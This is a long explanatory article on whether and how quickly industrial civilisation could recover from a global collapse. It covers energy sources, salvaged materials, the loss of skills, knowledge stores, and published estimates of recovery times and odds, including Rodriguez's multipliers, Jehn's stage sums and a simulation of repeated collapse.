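Vehicles can run on wood. A gasifier burns wood in limited air, producing a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen that can fuel an ordinary engine. Many Europeans fitted gasifiers to their vehicles during the fuel shortages of the world wars. Engines can also run on alcohol made from crops or wood, though fuelling even one car this way would take a very large area of land. Both methods would suit a few tractors and ambulances much better than mass transport. Dartnell suggests electric trains and trams for moving people and goods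 in bulk.

The electricity could come from windmills or waterwheels, which can spin a magnet inside a coil of wire to produce a current. Medieval millwrights could have built such a generator if they had known about electromagnetism, and Dartnell imagines survivors combining that knowledge with a medieval windmill. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators from car alternators and other scavenged parts.

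Rodriguez cites a test in which researchers fitted a traditional windmill with a generator and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That would cover the total energy use of one average European, or a little over half of the roughly 90,000 an average American uses. A few windmills could light a town's streets and run a workshop, but they could not supply its people with as much energy as people in rich countries use now. Water turbines produce much more where rivers are steep, so Dartnell thinks the best places for industry without coal would be parts of Scandinavia or Canada, which have both fast rivers and large forests.

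Survivors probably couldn't go straight to making solar panels. The cells need silicon about as pure as that in computer chips, and only an advanced society with plenty of energy could purify it. When Wiblin suggested making cruder cells, Dartnell replied that output probably falls steeply as the silicon gets less pure. Existing panels would work for a while, but survivors couldn't replace them.

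### Metal and machines in the ruins

Most of the metal that people have mined still exists, unlike the coal they have burned. Dartnell notes that even badly corroded steel is a very rich ore, which people could smelt with the methods of earlier smiths. Sound scrap is better still, because the oxygen has already been removed and a smith only has to heat and reshape it. The energy saving is greatest for aluminium, since melting scrap takes about 5% of the energy needed to make the metal from ore. The land needed for charcoal would therefore be much less of a constraint at first, when a small population could reuse the metal left by eight billion people.

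Rodriguez describes a machinist who built a complete metalworking shop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, as many hobbyists have done since. He had modern knowledge and other people grew his food, so this shows only that the materials are sufficient.

Some materials would decay too soon to help with rebuilding. Rodriguez estimates that some iron and steel objects would survive for thousands of years, reinforced concrete for several hundred, brick for up to a hundred and wood for a few decades. Buildings would fail sooner than their materials, with skyscrapers standing for less than a century. Concrete would be plentiful but hard to reuse, since it can't be melted down and recast like steel.

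Dams may be the most valuable structures left standing. Their concrete could last a long time, but the turbines and generators need lubricants, insulation and spare parts. Without skilled care, the machines would probably stop within years. Survivors who kept a hydroelectric plant running would have a large supply of power from the start. If the plant stopped, later generations might still inherit a sound dam and seized machinery that they could copy.

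Some minerals would also be harder to find. Industry needs sulphur to make sulphuric acid, which is used to make fertilisers, batteries and explosives, but miners have already taken most of the sulphur from easily accessible volcanic deposits. Survivors could get it by roasting pyrite (fool's gold), a common mineral, but this would take more knowledge of chemistry than their ancestors needed.

### Would a shortage stop recovery or only slow it?

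The best argument that a lack of easy coal and oil would stop recovery is that people learned to build efficient machines by first using wasteful ones that burned cheap coal. The first steam engines wasted most of their fuel, but owners tolerated them because they pumped water out of coal mines, where fuel was almost free. Engineers then spent decades improving them. Dartnell doubts that anyone would have tested such wasteful prototypes if every load of fuel had come from a woodland, or that a society could go straight to the precise parts of an internal combustion engine without practising on steam. Alternatives such as efficient turbines and wood-fired power stations have the same problem, because they need good steel and exact machining, which people first developed in an economy that ran on coal.

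This argument is strong for a society that starts with nothing, especially if it has lost all record of the industrial age. It is weaker for survivors who can take a turbine apart, because they would not need to build wasteful prototypes to learn that engines are possible. They could begin with waterwheels and generators. They would struggle to make parts precisely enough, but that depends more on skill than on fuel.

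The land shortage is a better reason to expect a slow recovery. It could keep a society at a modest level of industry for a long time, with iron for tools but not for skyscrapers, unless people found coal or built enough hydroelectric dams. No country has industrialised fully on wood and water alone, so we don't know how far a society could get with them.

Rodriguez thinks scarcer natural resources would slow recovery and leftover machines and materials would speed it up. She guesses that together they would multiply its speed by between 0.5 and 1.5, and that the net effect is probably positive. This is little more than a hunch, and she asks someone else to give it more thought. But the machines would rust over time while the coal stayed in the ground, so a recovery that began within a century would have a much better chance than one that began after a thousand years.

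Depletion of easily reached coal and oil would probably slow reindustrialisation rather than prevent it, as long as some surface coal remains. The risk of never reindustrialising would be greater if people had burned that coal before the collapse, or if civilisation had already collapsed and recovered several times.

### Coal as insurance

MacAskill argues that people should stop burning coal partly so that survivors of any future collapse could use it. A Happier World, a video channel that summarised his chapter on collapse, says that if a catastrophe killed 99% of humanity, the 80 million survivors would probably need coal to industrialise because renewable energy would be difficult to recreate at first, and that they would have a very hard time without easily accessible coal.

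The woodland figures suggest this overstates the problem for a group of that size, which would need only 1% or 2% of the world's forests even at Europe's present level of energy use. Coal would matter more to their descendants, once they had cleared the land for farming again.

The amount of coal worth saving is small. One per cent of the world's coal, more than ten billion tonnes, would last little more than a year at today's rate of use, but about 200 years at Britain's 1850 rate of production. Mining companies take the easiest coal first, though, so the last one per cent would be in the deepest and thinnest seams, which survivors could not use. People would have to deliberately leave some shallow deposits unmined, preferably in several countries and near navigable water.

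Coal will not run out soon, since about 133 years of it remain. Buying a large mine to close it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and holders of American federal leases must generally mine the coal or lose the lease. Replacing coal with cheaper clean energy would preserve far more of it, and climate change and air pollution already give governments reasons to do so. Less warming would also make farming easier for survivors.

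*The Case for a Strategic U.S. Coal Reserve for Climate and Catastrophes* proposes mining some coal now and storing it, which its supporters think would be better insurance than leaving it in the ground. Survivors could shovel it from a heap without reopening a mine, and politicians could offer miners work while cutting coal burning. But a stockpile has to be very large to matter, as 50 million tons would match only one year of Britain's output in 1850. Heaps of coal can also catch fire by themselves, and a government might burn the reserve in an ordinary energy crisis. A modest stockpile could help survivors restart a few furnaces and railways, but untouched shallow seams would be a safer store for later centuries.

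## How much knowledge would be lost, and can it be stored?

Scrap metal, charcoal and an intact dam would help survivors only if they knew how to use them. A catastrophe could destroy that knowledge quickly, by killing the specialists, or slowly, as each generation learned a skill slightly less well than the one before. Rodriguez thinks a lack of ideas has held back growth more than a lack of resources or machines. She describes a trap in which farmers grow barely enough to live on. They can't risk a harvest on an untested method, so yields stay low and the population stays too small to produce many new ideas.

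### How many experts would survive

If a catastrophe kills 99% of people at random, 1% of the experts in any skill should survive. The chance that none do is 0.99^N, where N is the number of experts beforehand. The table compares this scenario with one in which 99.99% of people die.

| Experts beforehand | Expected survivors (99% die) | Chance that none survive | Expected survivors (99.99% die) | Chance that none survive |
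|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 100 | Almost 0 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | Almost 0 | 100 | Almost 0 |

In the interview that 80,000 Hours reprinted, Rodriguez describes a similar exercise for PhD chemists. Plenty would remain if 99% of people died, and she thinks the death rate would have to reach around 99.99% before the world would definitely lose some critical jobs. She adds that the most useful knowledge is usually the most common. Survivors might have no brain surgeons, but it is hard to see how they would forget that germs cause disease.

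Assuming that deaths are random is optimistic, because experts often work in the same places. If all 1,000 experts in a skill worked at ten sites, and each site had a 1% chance of escaping, there would be a 90% chance that nobody with the skill survived. Even ten scattered survivors might not be much use, since there would be only one for every eight million people and they might never meet. Some knowledge is also spread across teams. No single person knows how to run a whole power grid, so survivors would have to piece the job together from several people's memories and whatever manuals they could find.

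### Skills that nobody wrote down

Manuals leave out much of what experts do. According to *Human major transitions from the perspective of distributed adaptations*, much expertise is tacit. People who have mastered a skill may be unable to explain their methods, and may have forgotten the stages they went through as learners. A smith who judges the heat of iron by its colour may never have tried to describe the right shade.

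People also forget skills they don't use. *Use it or lose it* modelled whether Neanderthals in Europe could have relied on wildfires to light their campfires, and the simulated groups lost the practice more often than they kept it. Fading memory was a critical cause of the loss. People tend to forget how to carry out a procedure faster than they forget how to recognise something.

*Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* suggests that a society divided into specialist guilds may develop more skills but also lose them more easily. For example, Greece lost writing after the Bronze Age, when the fall of the palaces left the Linear B script with no experts and no use. Modern societies are unlikely to lose writing this way because most adults can read, but their industrial skills are much more like Linear B, since each belongs to a small group and is useful only while other industries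 work.

### Imperfect copying

Skills can disappear even while people are still practising them. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explains how with a model in which each learner copies the most skilled person available. Learners usually end up worse than that person by an amount α, but their results vary, and a few do better through luck or experiment. The spread of the results is β. If N people learn from one another, average skill changes in each generation by

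Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from copying the best person in the group, which grows with N because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. Average skill holds steady or improves only if N is at least e^(α/β − 0.577). The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to copy. Henrich hoped experiments would measure it for real tools, so the values below are only illustrations.

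| Difficulty of copying (α/β) | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 4 | 31 |
| 6 | 230 |
| 8 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 12,400 |

Henrich assumes that about a quarter of a population learns any one craft, leaving out children and one of the sexes. A group of 10,000 survivors would then have 2,500 learners, enough for the third skill in the table but not the fourth. Five such groups in regular contact would have 12,500, just enough to keep all four.

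Henrich developed the model to explain Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while mainlanders 200 kilometres away had hundreds more. Henrich lists bone tools, fish-hooks, barbed spears and fitted winter clothing among the things the Tasmanians had lost or never developed. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none after that. Climate is a poor explanation, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder place and still made nets, sewn clothes and bone-tipped arrows. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

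Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account. They say the only artefact the Tasmanians certainly stopped making was the bone point, which was easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and bark canoes, which were harder. Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that tested population size alongside other explanations for complex tools, and only two found that size mattered. And a shrinking group can keep a difficult skill if its members practise more.

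Replying in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues argue that most of these studies counted the population of one group, whereas the model depends on how many people share information, which may be far more. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill, but leave the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. In the simulations in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, small populations could likewise keep complex skills if their camps exchanged enough knowledge.

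Tasmania is weak evidence that isolation destroys difficult skills, since the one clear loss was an easy skill that people may have stopped wanting. The experiments are better evidence for the mechanism, though they can't run for centuries. If the model is roughly right, the number of survivors would matter less than whether they travelled and traded. Eighty million people in regular contact should keep nearly everything they still practised, but a few hundred who avoided strangers for generations might not.

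### Books and buildings

Rodriguez expects books to make up for many of these losses. The world has 2.6 million libraries, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. If 80 million people survived, those 700,000 would provide one library for every 114 survivors. Fire, floods and damp would soon destroy many of the books, but those in dry climates could last for centuries. She counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have extremely dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, though only some of those libraries would be in the dry regions. Survivors could also copy books, since they could make paper from wood pulp and ash, and permanent ink from plant galls and iron.

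Survivors would learn less from objects. People on the Torres Islands, in Vanuatu, lost the ability to build seagoing canoes for generations. Builders mostly stopped making concrete after the Romans and started again only in 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. Rodriguez says both societies lacked books, but the Romans had them. The architect Vitruvius described how builders mixed lime with volcanic ash, and copies of his work survived the Middle Ages. A written recipe and a finished building were not enough, perhaps because few builders read Latin or had a use for concrete. Printing has since produced far more copies of far more books, but survivors would still have to find the right one, understand it and want what it described.

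### The ideas that save the most time

Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that ordinary libraries are badly organised for rebuilding, because they explain how an advanced society does things now, not how to get there from nothing. His book *The Knowledge* tries to put the steps in order, beginning with those that need the fewest tools.

He would most want to pass on germ theory. For centuries people blamed disease on bad air or angry gods, which caused enormous suffering. Survivors who knew that germs cause disease could immediately start boiling water, digging latrines away from wells, and making soap from plant oil and ash. They could treat diarrhoea, historically one of the deadliest conditions, with clean water, sugar and salt.

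Survivors' descendants might stop believing in germs if they couldn't see them, so Dartnell connects germ theory with glass. He made glass in a weekend from sand, seashells, chalk and soda ash, and a skilled person could shape such glass into lenses for a microscope. He thinks the Romans could have built a microscope if somebody had told them how. His windmill-driven generator is a similar shortcut.

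People could have made some inventions much earlier than they did, so a few pages of instructions could save centuries. Other inventions took a long time because people had to improve their tools gradually. Rodriguez notes that the first precise metal screw thread took 200 to 300 years of refinement. Instructions would save much less time here, and survivors would do better to salvage a good screw and use it to cut others.

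*The Knowledge* is only about 300 pages long and covers mathematics in a single footnote. Dartnell admits that he makes some steps look easier than they would be. He drafted a ten-step guide to founding a democracy but dropped it because he decided that whoever had the biggest gun would decide how people were governed. He considered leaving out gunpowder but kept it because people also need explosives to dig mines and canals.

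### Vaults and manuals that already exist

Some stores hold living material and others hold instructions. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) describes the two vaults in the table, and Dartnell discusses the other collections.

| Store | What it holds | What users would need |
|---|---|---|
| Svalbard Global Seed Vault, Norway | More than a million seed samples from nearly every country | A ship to the Arctic, and records of what each seed is for |
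| Colossal Biosciences' BioVault, Dubai | Frozen cells from threatened species | A modern laboratory, and power to keep the cells frozen |
| Appropedia and similar websites | Designs for simple, repairable technology | A working computer with a saved copy, or a printout |
| Global Village Construction Set | A set of tools that people can use to build one another | A workshop and some metal |

In 2015 ICARDA, an agricultural research centre, withdrew seeds from the Svalbard vault after Syria's civil war cut it off from its own gene bank near Aleppo. Its staff grew them in Lebanon and Morocco and later sent fresh seeds back. The seeds were good and the system worked, but ICARDA had aircraft, trained staff and peaceful countries to work in. Only the institution that deposits seeds in Svalbard may withdraw them, which suits a war in one country much better than a worldwide collapse.

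Farmers would also need ordinary seed much closer to home. Many now buy hybrid varieties, whose high yields don't carry over reliably to the next generation. Dartnell suggests stocking granaries with traditional varieties whose seed farmers can save and replant each year. The granaries would hold far fewer varieties than Svalbard, but people could reach them on foot.

The instructions also need sorting. Dartnell downloaded about ten gigabytes of manuals on simple technology while writing his book, and found 80% of the material useless and about 5% extremely valuable. A hungry survivor probably couldn't do the same sorting, though someone with a year and a good library could.

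An earlier plan had no sorting problem because librarians would have chosen the books. After the first atomic bombs, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked the university's chief librarian, Keyes Metcalf, about burying microfilm in perhaps ten places. Metcalf planned to film 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They dropped the idea because news of it might cause panic, and because libraries in university towns would probably survive anyway. Rodriguez's notes include this account, which comes from Ord's *The Precipice*. Metcalf later worked to build up large collections of important books at universities in the southern hemisphere. That was probably the better plan, since librarians look after a collection that students use, while the location of buried microfilm could be forgotten.

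### Finding a store and using it

A store of knowledge helps only if survivors know it exists. Dartnell imagines large, conspicuous markers pointing them to the nearest one. Blanco and colleagues run a simulation in which such "recovery kits" raise the share of resources that survives a collapse. They warn that later generations might find a kit only by accident and then have to work out what it meant. Languages change, and a reader who has never seen a machine may not recognise a drawing of one.

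Most research on sending messages to the distant future concerns nuclear and toxic waste. Some proposals change the landscape or leave objects that people can understand on sight, and others rely on education to pass the message down. The first kind would work even if every school had closed. But a warning at a waste site only has to convince people to keep away, while a recovery manual has to teach them to do something difficult.

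Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do it. Someone can know how a bicycle's gears work without being able to ride it. A buried manual can supply the first kind of knowledge, but readers would have to learn how to do things by practising, with no teacher to correct them, and those without spare food could not risk many failures. For skills such as midwifery or smithing, paying people to keep practising and teaching would probably protect more than another archive. Germ theory is easier to store because people can act on it with little skill.

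Hardly anyone has tested whether readers could follow the instructions. Dartnell says he takes keen undergraduates to a forest for a weekend each year to try parts of *The Knowledge*. He also proposed a television series in which engineers would spend a year on a desert island building what they could, but nobody made it. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund, said it wanted to pay for "civilizational recovery drills", but it closed that year when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. A realistic drill would take thousands of people and many years. A much cheaper test would be to give strangers the pages on glass or generators, let them work without help, and rewrite the instructions wherever they got stuck.

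## How long would recovery take, and how likely is it?

Estimates of how long industrial civilisation would take to return range from about a century to more than 30,000 years, and opinions on how likely it is to return vary just as widely. Much of the spread comes from different assumptions about what survivors would start with. *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, a research proposal, calls the likelihood of recovery "underspecified", because some kinds of recovery may be unlikely even where others are likely. Most published estimates concern industrial technology.

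### Adding up the stages of history

In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Jehn imagines survivors who have gone back to foraging and adds up how long each stage of development took in the past.

| Stage | Evidence | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers to settled farmers | Prehistoric population downturns, and the spread of farming in the Near East | 2,000 |
| Settled farmers to a society like medieval England | Growth in complexity in 23 regions | 2,500 |
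| Medieval society to a modern economy | The share of workers in farming since 1300 | 500 |

The stages add up to about 5,000 years. Jehn draws random values for each stage to account for uncertainty, which gives a range of 3,400 to 8,500 years.

The evidence is best for the middle stage. Wand and Hoyer found that measures of social complexity in the Seshat database usually rose along an S-shaped curve, with most of the growth within about 2,500 years. The evidence for the earliest stage is much weaker. Jehn uses the longest downturns in the radiocarbon record as a rough guide, but foragers regaining their old numbers is a different process from foragers learning to farm. He gets better support from a review which found that farming in the Near East took about 2,000 years to go from early attempts to an established way of life.

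All three figures measure how long a change took once it was under way, in places that completed it. They leave out the wait before it began, which was very long for farming. Jehn accepts that his figure applies only to favourable conditions, such as a warm and stable climate. He thinks survivors would probably return to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years if they had not badly damaged the planet, since people in China, Europe and America all reached that level independently. He is much less sure that they would advance beyond that level.

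Jehn may also be too pessimistic about the last stage. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years by copying countries that had already industrialised. He sets this case aside because survivors of a global collapse would have nobody to copy. But they would have ruins and books to learn from, so they should industrialise at a speed somewhere between that of modern China and early modern Europe.

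His estimate of 5,000 years applies to survivors who have lost everything. By the same figures, survivors who kept farming would need about 3,000 years, and those who also kept towns and states would need about 500.

### Dividing the first climb

Rodriguez starts with people who already farm. She estimates that they would take 10,000 years on average to industrialise if conditions were the same as the first time, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did. She then adjusts for the remains of a previous civilisation by guessing a multiplier for each thing that would speed up or slow down recovery.

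| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Scarcer fuel and ores, but leftover machines and metal | × 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Books and remembered knowledge | × 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and medicine | × 1.1 to 3 |
| Inherited institutions and values | × 5 to 10 |
| Hostility to technology after the disaster | × 0.9 to 1 |
| All five multiplied together | × 2.7 to 90 |

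A footnote in her draft says she added the multipliers, but she could only have got her published range of 3 to 90 by multiplying them. Dividing 10,000 years by 90 and by 2.7 gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years. Dividing 90,000 years by the same numbers gives her pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Her multiplier for institutions makes by far the biggest difference to the estimate, and she calls it very speculative. She argues that people could have got through the Middle Ages much sooner if they had understood and used the scientific method, and that laws, religions and political customs often last longer than machines. But her definition of a global collapse includes the fall of governments, and western Europe after Rome shows how much people can lose when the institutions behind a market disappear. Without the institutions multiplier, the speed-up factor shrinks to between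 0.5 and 9, and her recovery estimate of 100 to 3,700 years becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

Her ranges also understate how much the wait could vary, because they cover only the average wait. If industry has the same chance of starting every year, as she assumes, the wait would be more than three times the average in one history out of 20. For an average of 3,700 years, that is more than 11,000 years.

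One commenter on her draft thinks even foragers would need only about 200 years to recover. They would spend up to a century reaching something like ancient Athens, a farming society rich enough that some people could study, and another century working out how to build what they found in ruins and diagrams. The commenter argues that inventions took so long in the past mainly because nobody knew what to look for, and because rulers preferred monuments to research, but that a ruler who knew cannons and aircraft were possible would fund them.

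This is a good argument about motivation but a weaker one about the work of rebuilding, as the loss of Roman concrete and the slow refinement of the metal screw suggest. Another commenter, answering a similar claim that survivors would be "well into the 20th century" within ten years, pointed out that people had already used up the cheapest fuel and phosphate rock while industrialising the first time.

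### From waiting time to odds

Rodriguez turns her waiting times into probabilities by treating recovery as a race against extinction. Suppose natural disasters wipe out humanity once in E years on average, and recovery takes m years on average. If both have a constant chance of happening each year, the probability that recovery comes first is

E / (E + m)

For E, she uses work by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. Because our species has survived for at least 200,000 years, they concluded that the yearly risk of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. The longer record of the whole genus *Homo* suggests that it is below 1 in 870,000.

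| Average time to recover | Chance of recovery if E is 870,000 | Chance of recovery if E is 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 years | 99.99% | 99% |
| 1,000 years | 99.9% | 93% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 79% |
| 33,000 years | 96% | 30% |
| 300,000 years | 74% | 4% |

The middle column matches the 97% to 99.99% in her summary, except that its lowest figure is 96%. She seems to have rounded the speed-up to 3 at this point, which makes the longest wait 30,000 years instead of 33,000. The 300,000 years in the bottom row is her figure if farming and industry both take as long as they did the first time.

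The odds of recovery are high because natural extinction is so rare. Even if recovery took 97,000 years on average, humanity would have a 90% chance of recovering. The extinction rates are also upper bounds on the risk rather than best guesses, so her result is cautious in that respect. But they describe a species spread over several continents, and a few thousand survivors in one region would be easier to wipe out. They also leave out disasters that the survivors might cause themselves.

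A more basic problem is that the formula assumes people will, given enough time, either recover or die out, which leaves out the possibility that industry has become impossible. If there were a 10% chance of that, because the climate had become too hostile or some essential resource had gone, the chance of recovery would fall from 96% to 87%, and faster recovery could not raise it above 90%. Her figures are therefore better read as the chance of recovery if recovery is possible at all.

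Rodriguez no longer stands behind these estimates. She labels the draft outdated and has become less confident, mostly because of extreme warming, but she has not published new numbers. If such warming delayed recovery for hundreds of thousands of years, the bottom row of the table would apply.

The formula can also be used to apply Ord's test for when a collapse is as bad as extinction. In the interview that 80,000 Hours reprinted, he says a collapse meets the test if the survivors' world is more likely to end in extinction than in recovery, so they need not stay without civilisation until the end of time. This happens when the average time to recover is longer than E, which is 870,000 years, or 14,000 at the harsher rate. Jehn's estimate and Rodriguez's best guess are both well below 14,000 years, but Rodriguez's pessimistic range extends past it.

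### What people who have thought about it expect

MacAskill considers a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, leaving 80 million survivors, about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC. He calculates that date in the notes to What We Owe The Future by assuming a population of four million in 10,000 BC that grew by 0.04% a year. But the survivors would have modern tools, buildings and libraries. Many would know how to farm, and some would be engineers or chemists. MacAskill also concedes in a note that survivors of a massive catastrophe may not be comparable with a population that has always been small.

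He puts the chance of recovery at 95% or more with today's natural resources, and below 90% once people have used up the easily reached fossil fuels, according to a note quoted in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*. On his estimates, losing those fuels could double the risk of failure. The figures are personal judgements, not calculations. A Happier World's summary of his chapter says that returning to today's level could take centuries.

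Denkenberger is "fairly optimistic" about recovery from a nuclear war that left 10% to 30% of people alive, because of what people now know, but he says it is "not a sure thing". Anatomically modern humans took something like 100,000 years to get to where we are today, but he thinks they could have done it in a few centuries with today's knowledge and growth of 3% a year.

He also lists ways in which recovery could fail, most of them unrelated to coal. A disease might wipe out the grass family, which includes wheat, rice and maize. Almost every early civilisation lived on grasses, and the main exception was in the Andes, where people grew potatoes. The trauma might favour survivors who trust nobody outside their family, or the disaster might somehow do lasting damage to human intelligence. He added in comments on Rodriguez's draft that a persistent disease could keep people from living close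 together, and that costly fuel and minerals might keep the economy from ever growing faster than the population, which would leave people permanently poor.

In the same comment he guessed that such catastrophes would reduce humanity's long-term potential by about 10%. That figure includes the danger of recovering with worse values, so it is not quite an estimate of the chance of failing to recover. It is still far higher than Rodriguez's 0.01% to 3%, and close to MacAskill's figure for a world without easily accessible coal.

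Ord, who says he is not an expert on the question, has heard opinions ranging from a 99.9% chance of recovery to a 90% chance of no recovery. He finds the most pessimistic hard to believe because civilisation has arisen independently more than five times. That history makes a 90% chance of failing to redevelop farming and cities very hard to defend. The same figure is less hard to defend for industry, particularly if the survivors had lost all memory of it.

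### A simulation of collapse and recovery

Blanco and colleagues simulate 1,000 years of a civilisation that can collapse more than once. They measure the share of time the civilisation is active, partly because they are interested in whether astronomers could detect other civilisations.

Each simulated civilisation has a stock of resources and a level of technology. In every active year, its technology rises and its stock falls by fixed amounts. It collapses if the stock reaches zero or, in some scenarios, if a random disaster strikes, which has a small chance of happening each year. It then loses part of its technology and all of its resources, and stays inactive for a set number of years before regaining a fixed fraction of its original stock and starting again.

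They apply these rules to ten imagined futures, which range from an authoritarian state short of resources to an egalitarian society with plenty. They run the simulation 200 times for each future, with slightly different inputs. The share of time that a society is active ranges from 0.38 to 1.00. The table shows five of the ten futures, none of which includes many random disasters.

| Scenario | Starting stock | Use per year | Pause (years) | Stock restored | Average collapses | Share of time active |
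|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 100 | 10% | 6.6 | 0.38 |
| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 60 | 20% | 7.5 | 0.57 |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 70 | 35% | 2 | 0.87 |
| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 70 | 35% | 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

The Ouroboros scenario has no random disasters, so we can work it out by hand. A stock of 800, used at 1.3 a year, lasts 615 years. After a 70-year pause, the civilisation restarts in year 685 with 35% of its original stock, or 280, which lasts another 215 years. It collapses again around year 901, pauses until year 971, and is active for the remaining 29 years. In total it is active for 860 of the 1,000 years, a fraction of 0.86. The simulation's 0.87 is slightly higher, probably because in some runs the second collapse comes so late that part of the pause falls after year 1,000.

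The generous starting stock makes the civilisation look steadier than it is. After its first collapse, it is active for only 215 of every 285 years, or 75% of the time.

Blanco and colleagues conclude that the rate of resource use and the fraction of the resource stock restored after a collapse usually matter most, so using fewer resources may do at least as much to avoid collapse as reducing outside dangers. They leave surviving technology out of their comparison because it has a "negligible effect". In their model it can have no effect at all, since a civilisation counts as active whenever it has resources, and technology does not change how fast it uses them, how long it stays inactive or how much it recovers. They nonetheless recommend decentralised power grids and communications as a way to keep more technology through a collapse.

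The ranking of the other inputs also depends on how far the researchers varied them. In the Ouroboros scenario, by hand calculation, raising the restored fraction across their range, from 10% to 80%, lifts the active share from 0.79 to 0.93. Cutting the pause across their range, from 100 years to 5, lifts it from 0.83 to 0.99. Over these ranges, shortening the pause therefore helps slightly more in this scenario than restoring a larger fraction.

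The inputs are assumptions. The paper says its values for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation", and some are odd. Living with the Land is meant to be a low-impact society, but it has the highest rate of resource use of the ten scenarios, so it spends most of its time collapsed. Golden Age never collapses because its resource use and risk of disaster are both zero.

The simulation can't be used to estimate how long recovery would take or how likely it is, because the researchers chose how long each collapse lasts and no simulated civilisation dies out or stays collapsed permanently. It is more useful as a reminder that a civilisation that recovers once may have to do so again.

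### If each rebuilding is harder than the last

*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* argues that regaining today's technology would only return people to the stage at which they could destroy themselves, and that what matters in the long run is whether they ever get beyond it. The essay assumes that the danger ends only when people have spread to other stars.

If the yearly risk of collapse is r and the dangerous period lasts N years, the chance of getting through it is (1 − r)^N. With a risk of 0.3% a year and a period of 120 years, that chance is 70%. We have already survived the roughly 80 years since 1945, so our own chance of getting through the remaining 40 would be 89%.

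A later civilisation would have a longer dangerous period, because earlier ones would have taken the easiest fuel and ores and it would develop more slowly. The essay calls this friction. If each collapse multiplies the length of the period by f, the chance for the k-th civilisation is

(1 − r)^(N × f^(k−1))

With f = 4, the second civilisation would face 480 dangerous years and the third 1,920. The table uses the same 0.3% risk and 120-year starting length. Its last two columns extend the essay's model to count every later attempt as well as the second.

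| Friction (f) | Second civilisation gets through | Any later one does, if people always recover | Any later one does, if each recovery has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no harder) | 70% | Almost 100% | 86% |
| 1.4 | 60% | 92% | 78% |
| 4 | 24% | 24% | 21% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

If friction is low, people get several good chances, and the odds of recovering each time matter a lot. If friction is 4 or more, success depends almost entirely on the next attempt, and raising the chance of recovery from 90% to 100% adds only three percentage points to the chance of success. In the essay's most extreme example, with a lower yearly risk of 0.1% but a friction of 16, a collapse cuts the chance of success from 96% to 15%, which makes it about 84% as bad as extinction.

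The author says the friction is extremely hard to estimate, even to within orders of magnitude, and bases the values loosely on how much energy different sources return for the energy people spend on them. A friction of 1.4 describes a world with one main shortage that people can work around. At 16, people might have to run nearly everything on solar power with no gains in efficiency, or live on much less habitable land.

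Rodriguez and others have argued that leftover metal and machines would make rebuilding easier. The author thinks this would help only briefly. If 5% of a metal is lost each time it is recycled, about half is gone after 13 rounds, or 130 years at one round per decade. A civilisation that rose again a thousand years later would find much of the rest corroded.

The yearly risk is just as uncertain. The essay uses published estimates of 0.1% and 0.3%, and its own higher estimate of 1.6%, based on Cold War near misses. It multiplies guesses about the chance of avoiding nuclear war in three incidents: the Cuban missile crisis, a disagreement during that crisis among a Soviet submarine's officers about firing a nuclear torpedo, and a false alarm in 1983. The result is a 35% chance that the world would have avoided nuclear war since 1945, or a risk of 1.3% a year, which the essay rounds up to account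 for other dangers. But these are estimates of the risk of nuclear war, and many people who have studied the question doubt that even a large war would bring down civilisation everywhere.

The author accepts that the argument would not matter if very capable AI arrived within a decade or so and either killed everyone or solved humanity's other problems. A commenter suggested that friction and risk may not be independent. A society short of energy and minerals might have to live more sustainably, and so be less likely to collapse, though weapons left over from the previous civilisation could make collapse more likely. The effect on risk could matter as much as the friction itself. If scarcity made development four times slower but also cut the yearly risk to a quarter, the second civilisation would face 480 years at a yearly risk of 0.075%, and its chance of getting through would still be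 70%.

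## What kind of society would come out of a recovery?

A world that rebuilt its industry could also have slavery, hereditary rulers or a single global dictatorship. Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risk, discusses this possibility in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection edited by Miguel Centeno and three Princeton colleagues. He thinks a collapse is unlikely to be permanent or lead to extinction, though he can't rule out either. He considers it more important to ask which political and ethical systems would dominate the rebuilt world, because they could be much worse for later progress than today's. Few people have tried to answer this question. Rodriguez, for example, left "unrecoverable dystopias" out of her study of extinction.

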